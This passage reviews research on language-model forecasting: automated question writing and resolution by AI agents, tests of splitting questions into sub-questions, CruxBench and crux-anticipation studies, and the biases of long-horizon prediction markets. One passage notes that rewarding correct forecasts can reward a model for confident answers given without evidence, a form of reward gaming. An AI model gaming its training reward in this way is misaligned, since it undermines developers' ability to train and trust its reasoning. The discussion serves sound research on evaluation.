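Forecasting is harder to split because the sub-questions have uncertain answers too. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used sub-questions only to search for news. For an election, their system would search for polls when working from the question alone, and for campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events when it wrote sub-questions first. The two methods used different searches and found about equally relevant articles, so the system ran both. The articles improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186, and further training brought the full system to 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowds on forecasting platforms. It is unclear from these scores how much the sub-questions contributed, because Halawi and colleagues compared the search methods only by the relevance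 of the articles.

### From a news story to a question

Testing whether splitting helps takes hundreds of questions with known outcomes, and people write such questions slowly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write and resolve them. Each agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning and searching the web. The paper comes from FutureSearch, the forecasting company whose advice on resolution criteria was discussed earlier.

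The process started from 2,000 news articles and 500 written explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. An agent read each text and proposed up to seven rough questions. The agent needed web research at this stage because models without it wrote questions about events that organisers had already rescheduled, or named sources that did not exist.

A second agent turned each of the 14,073 rough questions into a precise one. It was instructed to define every important term and to make sure that some source would give the answer by 31 December 2025. For example, a question about whether Putin and Zelensky will meet needs a definition of "meeting". A question about war between China and Taiwan can be replaced with one about how many missiles one side fires at the other within 24 hours. The agent was also told not to ask whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion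 according to a consultancy's report, because the consultancy might not publish one.

The agent could change a question's numbers to make the answer as uncertain as possible, and its instructions prioritized question quality over faithfulness to the rough version. This makes sense for testing forecasters, but someone who cared about the rough question could end up with a precise answer to a different one, as happened with the Metaculus questions on general AI.

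Three more agents then checked each question:

- The quality checker asked whether more research would improve a forecast, and whether two good forecasters could reasonably disagree.
- The ambiguity checker went through the terms, dates and thresholds, and estimated how far people who read the source would agree on the outcome.
- The resolvability checker opened the named source to see whether an agent could find the answer there.

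Only questions with the highest grade from all three were kept. Removing duplicates then left 1,499, or 11% of the original number. Expert forecasters looked at 149 of them and accepted about three-quarters. They considered 17% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

A filter this strict favours events that officials record, such as drug approvals and International Monetary Fund loans. Many of the most important questions about AI, such as whether a company has lost control of a system, would probably not pass it.

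### Settling the questions automatically

In January 2026, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched the outcome of each question. If they disagreed, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made a fourth attempt. The agents answered yes to 436 questions and no to 1,058, and annulled five.

An expert then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found that the agents had got four wrong. Two had the opposite answer, and two should have been annulled. The expert would have annulled three questions in total. One depended on data that the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown, and the other two named sources that never published the necessary figures.

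From this sample Bosse and colleagues estimate that the agents settle about 95% of questions correctly and that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. This is impressive for a process with no human editor, but the sample of 100 is small, and the 95% interval for the annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate. There was also less time for problems to arise, since all the questions closed within about three months, while some Metaculus questions stay open for years. The process more clearly saves labour. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with help from AI, so settling all 1,499 at that rate would have taken about 325 hours.

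The agents' mistakes show that a model can read a definition and still not apply it. Gemini often accepted the snippet in a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. One question was whether the US transport department would list any road-safety grants between two dates. Gemini looked at the current web page, saw that it was last updated between the dates, and answered. Claude looked up archived copies of the page or, with a different prompt, found that it couldn't verify the answer. Another question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list. Gemini got this wrong because it found no news of any additions and concluded there were none.

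Voting can't fix errors that all the copies of a model share. The three Gemini agents disagreed on only 131 questions, and they never voted to annul one. Questions about AI may be especially prone to such errors, because many depend on whether something happened inside a company that had no reason to announce it.

### The splitting experiment

Bosse and colleagues tested splitting on a random 500 of the 1,499 questions. An agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each, with background and resolution criteria. It was told to write sub-questions that differed from one another and had uncertain answers. Each also had to make sense by itself, because the agents answering it could not see the main question. GPT-5 researched and forecast each sub-question. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using the sub-questions, GPT-5's forecasts and research on them, and GPT-5's research on the main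 question.

The final forecaster could give the sub-forecasts any weight, but it was instructed not to rely on them too heavily. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro forecast the same 500 questions using only the research on the main question.

| | Brier score | 95% interval | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sub-questions | 0.141 | 0.122–0.161 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With sub-questions | 0.132 | 0.115–0.149 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

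The gain of 0.009 is modest but useful. On the full set of questions, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster improved the score by 0.015, from 0.149 to 0.134.

The large overlap between the two intervals is only weak evidence against a difference between the methods, because both sets of forecasts cover the same questions. Some questions are hard for everybody, which widens both intervals without making the difference between the methods any less certain. A bootstrap gives better evidence by drawing new samples from the existing questions and comparing the two methods in each. The forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of 10,000 samples. The paper's abstract calls the improvement significant, but it falls short of the usual standard, which would require about 97.5%.

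The last two columns help to explain where the gain came from. If the forecasts are sorted into ten groups by probability, the Brier score breaks down as

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a group and the share of those events that happened. Refinement measures how well the groups separate events that happened from events that didn't, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is yes, so it is the same for both methods.

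Splitting reduced the calibration error by 0.018 but also reduced refinement by 0.008. The extra research therefore gave the model better calibrated probabilities without helping it tell likely events from unlikely ones, and there may be easier ways to improve calibration. The models in the study gave average forecasts of 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. If a model averages 37%, subtracting eight points from every forecast would improve its Brier score by about 0.006, or two-thirds of the gain from splitting. Forecasters could have known to make roughly this correction in advance, since about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes. Such corrections don't always work, though. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear gain from recalibrating the forecasts of a later Gemini model on other questions.

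Splitting the question also changed the amount and timing of the research. With three to five sub-questions, the final forecaster had roughly four to six times as much research to use. Most of it was done two days later, so it could include newer information. A fair test would compare this with the same amount of research done on the same day without splitting, for example by having GPT-5 research the main question four more times. If the forecasts using sub-questions were still better, the gain would be due to splitting. Bosse and colleagues didn't need this control because they were checking whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions, but without it the result is weak evidence for splitting.

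They report no scores for the sub-questions, although each had its own resolution criteria and the same agents could have resolved them. Those scores would show whether the final forecasts improved most when the sub-forecasts were accurate.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to questions about AI. Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI, and the largest was regulation and policy. The questions also had to close within about ten weeks of the research. An agent that splits a question about next month's trade talks can look up who has agreed to attend, but it will mostly find opinions if the question is about superintelligence in 2040.

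### Tests with and without research

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, came closer to isolating the effect of splitting. In their first experiment, they asked four models from 2024 for a probability on each of 100 questions, adding one instruction at a time to the same plain request. Their second experiment combined instructions, borrowed prompts from other researchers and added two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score. A positive number means worse forecasts.

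| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Event decomposition | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from parts) | +0.008 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider two or three related events first | +0.023 |

Only the last change was statistically significant, and only in the main analysis. A simpler analysis also found harm, but the result was not significant after a correction for testing many prompts. The margins of error for the three prompts that split the question are about ±0.011. Event decomposition and the Fermi estimate are therefore unlikely to give a gain as large as the one Bosse and colleagues found, but it is quite possible that time decomposition does.

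The harmful prompt resembles the conditional branches in the first section, but it leaves out part of the calculation. The model had to list related statements and give new odds for the main event if each statement were true, but it didn't have to estimate how likely the statements were or what the odds would be if they were false. A model that lists mainly events that make a yes more likely will then have several reasons to raise its forecast and none to lower it. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, higher than any model's average across all the prompts in that experiment, which fits this explanation.

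The models in this study had only the question and their existing knowledge, so splitting could only reorganize that knowledge. Splitting may therefore help mainly by making a model search more widely or think longer, as it may have done in niplav's test of GPT-4.

Murphy's agent writes its sub-questions as it researches. After every search, it updates short notes with a probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. Those open questions guide the next search. This process is closer to Wiśniewski's trees than to a list of sub-questions fixed in advance.

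Murphy compared the agent on 400 questions with one that had the same tools but kept no notes. He reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. The notes added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points lower with them, a difference that could be chance. Bosse and colleagues' experiment showed a gain of about 1.2 points on the same scale, though the questions were different.

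The notes contain much more than open questions, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of splitting alone. Murphy doesn't know why the notes helped one family of models and not the other. Repeated runs of the Gemini models agreed much more closely when the models kept notes. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the typical spread between runs fell by about two-thirds. So the notes may have helped partly by making the forecasts vary less, as averaging does.

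Forecasts got worse with the stricter arithmetic of Bayes' theorem. Murphy had a model rate how typical each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, and used the theorem to combine the ratings. Burns and Pearl's students had made similar estimates from cause to effect. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, worse than the 70.4 scored by the agent that revised its own notes.

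One of Murphy's examples shows how much a single sub-question can change a forecast. In early 2025 President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America, and the agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the new name before July. In one of its five runs, it worked out that the site used fixed map images that somebody would have to redraw, and lowered its forecast from 65% to 28%. It missed this in the other four runs, and the average forecast was 57%. The site did not display the new name in time. The next section covers CruxBench, which tests whether models can find sub-questions that matter.

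### Sub-questions as training signals

Developers could also use sub-questions to train forecasting models. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that rewarding a model for correct forecasts can also reward bad reasoning. A model that says 99% without any evidence earns almost the full reward whenever the event happens, whereas bad reasoning rarely produces the right answer to a hard mathematics problem. Lee and colleagues suggest also rewarding the model's forecasts of related events. A model that forecasts an election would also have to forecast the October polls and whether two candidates will form an alliance, and it is less likely to get all of these right by luck.

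Lee and colleagues suggest writing the sub-questions using either what people knew when the main question opened or what turned out to matter. Hindsight would probably produce more relevant sub-questions, but it could also give away the answer. For example, if most elections have no sub-question about whether a candidate will withdraw, including one strongly hints that a candidate did. They did not test the proposal. The nearest evidence they cite comes from a forecasting contest for AI systems on Metaculus, whose winner improved its forecasts by asking about related possibilities at the same time. When the question was whether the economy would shrink for the first time in the autumn, for example, the winner also asked about the summer and the winter.

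In *ALPHABET* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model on repeated forecasts of the same question. The model searched for news and forecast each event on several dates before the outcome was known, and they scored every forecast against that outcome. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores use Brier's original version of the measure, so they can't be compared with the scores of around 0.13 above.

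Ye and colleagues split the forecaster's error into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding all the evidence available on the day of the forecast, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that the evidence doesn't support. They paired one model's evidence with another's judgement and found that training reduced both gaps. The same method would be a good way to test whether splitting questions helps. One model could forecast from research that a second model collected using sub-questions, and again from research of the same length that the second model collected without them.

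### Answers that no outcome can settle

No event will show whether a pause in AI development would be worthwhile, or whether an essay on the subject is any good. Developers often grade essays and other open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. A person or a language model checks the answer against one criterion at a time and adds up the points. In OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, doctors wrote the criteria for answers to medical questions, and a model checks the answers against them.

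A rubric for an essay on chip sales to China might give points for:

- stating how much trade the author would give up for a gain in security
- giving a dated forecast of Chinese chip output with and without a ban
- answering the argument that a ban would help Huawei

Two graders will usually agree on whether an essay contains a dated forecast, even if they disagree about the policy. Once the date has passed, somebody can score the forecast too. But the points for each criterion are a value judgement, because whoever sets them decides how much an omission matters. An essay can also meet every criterion and still be poorly argued.

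Bosse and colleagues used three checkers, which are a simple example of this kind of grading. The ambiguity checker had to answer five smaller questions before giving its overall grade. The experts rejected about a quarter of the questions they saw, so a high grade is not always reliable.

Lee and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to a forecaster's reasoning. The judge would be a model trained on pairs of explanations that experts had compared. One existing training method already applies a very crude criterion of this type by penalizing Chinese text in the reasoning of a model that forecasts in English.

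They also propose a way to score vague questions without a rubric, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. The model would answer once, then again later with more information, and the closer its first answer was to the second, the higher its reward would be. Like reciprocal scoring, this method doesn't need an outcome, but a model that was wrong in the same way both times would get the full reward.

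## Whether language models can find the sub-questions that matter

In Bosse and colleagues' splitting experiment, an AI agent wrote the sub-questions, and nobody checked whether they were worth asking. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether models can find useful sub-questions. CruxBench uses betting-market prices to measure how informative a model's sub-questions turn out to be. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tests whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will disagree about.

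### Reading informativeness from a price

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. A contract there pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 24 cents suggests a chance of about 24%. For each question, the researchers picked a 30-day window at random and gave a model up to ten news articles published before the window began. The model could not search the web and had to write one yes-or-no sub-question that would be settled within the window. Another model then looked up the answer and the time it became known. In a sample, human checkers agreed with that second model on both in 92.6% of cases.

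The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average price in the 24 hours before that time and the average in the 24 hours after it. McCaslin and colleagues used the same measure to calculate value of information, but their forecasters estimated what they would believe after a yes and after a no. Market prices show only how traders reacted to the actual answer. Averaging the scores of many sub-questions solves this problem. In the earlier example, a sub-question had a 20% chance of a yes and a value of information of 0.064 bits. A yes would score 0.222 bits and a no 0.024, so the scores of many such sub-questions would average 0.064. The method can therefore grade a model that has written hundreds of sub-questions, but not an individual sub-question.

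The averaging works only if prices before the answer are neither too high nor too low on average. Dai and colleagues sorted the sub-questions into ten groups by the price before the answer. In every group, the average price after the answer was within one percentage point of the average price before it.

Prices move all the time, so even a pointless sub-question would get a positive score. Dai and colleagues therefore calculated a random-timing baseline, the average score over every hour in the window, and a hindsight ceiling, the highest score at any hour. No model could be expected to reach the ceiling, because the biggest price move may come from an event that nobody foresaw.

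Most of the ordinary movement probably came from real news rather than noise. According to a result in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), if people update their beliefs rationally, those beliefs should on average move exactly as much as their uncertainty falls. At random moments in the CruxBench markets, prices moved by 0.007 bits on average, close to the average fall in uncertainty of 0.009 bits.

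### What the eight models scored

Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions. The last column of the table shows how much the market's uncertainty fell, which should have the same average as the main score if there are enough questions.

| Model | Score (bits) | 95% interval | Fall in uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 | 0.011 |
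| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003–0.020 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005–0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.015 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 | 0.011 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hindsight ceiling | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 | 0.199 |

Only the top three of the eight models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for testing multiple models. When one of Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions settled, the market gained about twice as much information as it did at a random time, and about an eighth as much as it did at the most eventful moment.

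Scores rose with general ability, and their correlation with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, was 0.90. That is a strong trend for eight models, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable. When models are scored by the fall in uncertainty instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the eight, comes fourth, and no model significantly beats random timing. Dai and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the divergence. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, the news is very informative, even though the winner is now less certain. The divergence scores this news at 0.737 bits, while the fall in uncertainty scores it at −0.531. Still, the two measures have the same long-run average, so they would agree more closely if 293 questions were enough to separate similar models.

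A single event can also have a large effect on a model's total score. In November 2025 the pop group NewJeans, which had been in a legal dispute with its label, announced that it would return. Four models had written sub-questions that the announcement settled, and each scored 0.502 bits, which was about an eighth of GPT-5.4's total over all 293 questions.

All eight models are older than the best ones of late 2026, because Dai and colleagues needed enough resolved questions about events after the models' training. If the trend holds, a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra would score higher.

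They also tested whether the sub-questions helped other models forecast. Three smaller models forecast each market question at the start of the window, first with only the news articles and then with one sub-question and its true answer as well. With Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Sub-questions from all eight models improved the score to some extent, but a real forecaster would not know the answers in advance. The median market price on the same questions was still better, at 0.116.

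GPT-5.4's sub-questions helped much less than expected from its third-place ranking. Many of its highest-scoring ones were about public announcements or statements of intent. These can move a price on the day they are made without making the final outcome much easier to predict.

The answers to the sub-questions were also a weak guide to the final outcomes. When the main event happened, 32.4% of the sub-questions had resolved yes, compared with 29.5% when it didn't. The difference could easily be chance. For the three strongest models it was 11 to 12 percentage points, though none of those differences was significant by itself. The comparison probably understates how informative the sub-questions were, because a yes can make the main event less likely. For example, a yes to "Will NewJeans appeal against the court ruling?" would have made a return less likely, so it would count against the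 sub-question even if it predicted the outcome well.

### Arrested, or arrested and charged

In October 2025 thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket asked whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Five models wrote sub-questions that an arrest would settle. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one on whether French police would publicly identify or arrest at least one suspect by 15 November, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one on whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by the same date.

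On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24 cents to 43 cents. The five sub-questions about an arrest each scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, but traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's sub-question about charges scored 0.002 bits.

Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the resolution criteria matter as well as the choice of event. Many sub-questions in the study were close paraphrases of each other with different criteria. When two sub-questions had very similar wording and both named a number, the numbers differed 84% of the time.

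But the example also shows that the score isn't quite the value of information that the experts estimated. On 21 October, when the window opened, learning that a suspect would be charged by mid-November would have told a forecaster at least as much as learning that one would be arrested, since the charge implies the arrest. The score leaves out whatever the market has learned before the sub-question settles, so it measures how surprising the answer still is when it arrives, not how much it would have told a forecaster on the day the model wrote the question.

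Price scores are most likely to understate a sub-question's value when it resolves as no because the event did not occur by the deadline, as 64.2% of the sub-questions in the study did. For example, if the police arrested nobody for a month, traders would lose a little hope each day, and the price would hardly move on the last one. The score would be close to zero, even though the month without an arrest could have been very informative. The Brier test avoids this problem because the forecasters received the answer at the start of the window, so it is better evidence than the price scores that strong models write useful sub-questions.

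### Predicting what forecasts will disagree about

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, start from the fact that a language model gives different answers when it forecasts the same event several times. They define a crux as a sub-question on which those forecasts disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They compared three ways of finding cruxes:

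- ask a model in advance what the forecasts will disagree about
- take one finished forecast and extract the factual claims it depends on
- take many finished forecasts, compare every pair, and extract the facts on which the two differ

Comparing many forecasts is the benchmark because it finds disagreements that actually occurred. The researchers wanted to know whether the two methods that use fewer resources would find the same cruxes.

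They used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and 15 events from Metaculus. Each game had nine forecasts, all based on the same set of scouting reports, with no new information from the web. Each Metaculus event had 29 or 30 forecasts, and each forecast began with its own web searches.

Two cruxes can be the same question in different words, so Reber and colleagues needed a way to match them. They pooled up to 25 cruxes from each of the two sets they were comparing. A small model scored every pair on whether settling one crux would settle the other, and a standard clustering method grouped similar cruxes. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both sets.

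A crux that matches no other forms a group of one, which can't contain cruxes from both sets, so even two very similar sets would have an overlap well below 100%. To estimate the overlap to expect, the researchers kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels showing which set each crux came from. With 25 cruxes in each set, for example, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both labels after a shuffle. The baseline is the average overlap over many shuffles.

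| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Overlap | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus events. Reber and colleagues correctly describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle, but the shuffle gives the overlap to expect if both sets came from the same source, not the overlap from random guessing. A model that predicted its disagreements perfectly would score about the same as the baseline, so the result shows that models are far from perfect at this, not that their predictions are worse than guesses.

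Cruxes from a single forecast did much better. They matched the baseline on Metaculus and were only 6.4 points below it in basketball. But they covered just 28.6% of the basketball cruxes from the many forecasts, while a random sample of the same size would have covered 37.8%.

Part of the problem is that the cruxes named in advance are vague. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one was whether free-throw shooting would be decisive. A crux that came out of the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers (lost possessions) against Arizona State on 7 March. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the model gave them, and the gap narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the cruxes named in advance still differed from those that came out of the forecasts.

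The turnover example also raises doubts about the standard. Iowa State's game against Arizona State was over, so anyone could look up the number. The forecasts differed because each was based on only one of three scouting reports on each team, and one report could omit a fact that another included. A model that had read all three would have no reason to expect disagreement about that fact. Some of the cruxes are therefore gaps in the information behind a particular forecast, which are worth finding but are not uncertainties about the future. The Metaculus test has a similar weakness, because the model that named cruxes in advance saw only the question, while the forecasts relied on web searches. A different model made those forecasts, so only the basketball games test whether a model can predict its own disagreements.

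The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The direction held for three other models, whose weights are public, and for stricter and looser definitions of a match. But the gap changed by about ten points when the researchers asked for a second set of advance cruxes on the Metaculus events. They also count every crux equally, so the missing ones might hardly affect the forecasts.

### Two meanings of the same word

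The two studies can both be right, because the sub-questions that would move a market price need not be the ones that divide a model's forecasts. Suppose a model makes 30 forecasts about the Louvre jewels, and in all of them an arrest is 50% likely and would greatly improve the chances of recovery. An arrest would move the market, but comparing the forecasts would not identify it as a crux, because they all treat it the same way. The turnover question did divide the basketball forecasts, but its answer had been public for over a week, so it would probably not have moved a betting price.

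Rosenberg and colleagues' study of people had a measure for each sense, value of information and value of discrimination. CruxBench estimates value of information. Reber and colleagues' cruxes are closer to value of discrimination, but they record only whether two forecasts disagree on a sub-question, not how much its answer would bring the forecasts together.

The sub-questions in CruxBench were also all named in advance, which was the method that did worst in Reber and colleagues' comparison. Perhaps models would score higher on CruxBench if they first forecast the market question many times, compared the forecasts and kept only the disagreements about events still to come. Neither study tried this. It would be cheap, since Reber and colleagues estimate that comparing all 36 pairs of forecasts for a basketball game costs six to eight cents.

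### Prices on distant questions

Dai and colleagues told their models that sub-questions are useful when the outcome is 20 years away, and gave nuclear safety in 2050 as the example. Their test could not include such distant questions, because the windows began no earlier than September 2025 and all the markets had resolved by 25 March 2026. Of 108,101 markets, 293 passed their filters, which removed small markets and windows in which the price stayed close to 0 or 100%. The researchers also dropped a few markets about rankings of AI models, because the model that looked up the answers couldn't get the data.

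A further problem with a market on a distant AI question is that prices far from resolution tend to be too close to 50%. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) studied 353 million trades on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The bias was strongest and most consistent in political markets, where a Kalshi contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution had about an 83% chance of paying out. On average across topics, the bias was absent in the last hour before resolution and clear for trades more than a month ahead.

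This would also lower CruxBench scores. Suppose news moves the true chance of an event from 10% to 30%, which should score 0.222 bits. With the bias Le found in political markets more than a month from resolution, prices would move only from about 22 to 38 cents. The score would be 0.095 bits, less than half what it should be.

The other problem is that few people want to bet on distant events. Maresca (2026) explains why in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* A trader who buys a contract for 50 cents and thinks the event is 60% likely expects to make 10 cents, whether the contract resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years she could make more by putting the 50 cents in a bond.

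Small probabilities make this worse. Suppose a market puts an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% and a trader is sure it should be 1%. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns 99 cents on average, after 24 years. A bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 95 cents into about $2.43 in that time. She and everyone who agrees with her will therefore leave the price at 5%.

Both exchanges now pay interest on open bets, which may help. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders. Traders put 75% of their wealth into the market when the event was four days away, but only 17% when it was two years away. Paying interest raised the two-year figure to 62%. It also removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy from the longer wait, though that loss was small. Human traders may behave differently, and two years is much shorter than the 24 in the example.

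Crowd forecasts on a platform like Metaculus could replace prices, because they don't tie up money. Researchers could check how far the median date for general AI moves when a sub-question settles. This would work only if enough forecasters updated their answers within days, and the score would reflect the crowd's beliefs about when AI will meet Metaculus' criteria, which include assembling a model car. It would also miss the slow changes that may matter most for AI, such as steady growth in computing power, because people adjust to those a little at a time.

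### Questions without a price

Reber and colleagues' method needs neither a market nor an outcome, so it can handle a question about 2050 as easily as one about next week. None of the 15 Metaculus events in their main study was about AI, but they illustrated the method with an AI question. Claude Opus 5.5 made 30 forecasts of whether the price software developers pay to connect to the best models through an API would halve by the end of 2027. Comparing all 435 pairs of forecasts produced 86 different cruxes.

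The method never identifies an assumption as a crux if every forecast shares it, however doubtful the assumption is. This problem is especially serious for distant questions. If all 30 forecasts of the date of superintelligence assumed that companies could keep building data centres at the current pace, comparing them would not identify public opposition to construction as a crux. Copies of one model are likely to share many such assumptions, just as the three Gemini agents in the last section made the same mistakes when they settled questions. Comparing forecasts from different companies' models, and from people, should reveal more of these assumptions.

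The method also excludes values by design, because its instructions for extracting cruxes allow only questions about objective facts, which somebody could in principle settle by examining the world. Given 30 answers to "Should governments pause AI development?", it could identify disagreements about how long a pause would hold or whether China would comply, but it would exclude disagreements about how many years of delayed medicine a given reduction in risk is worth. Somebody would have to look for disagreements about values separately. Reber and colleagues have not yet tested the method on open-ended requests like the question about a pause.
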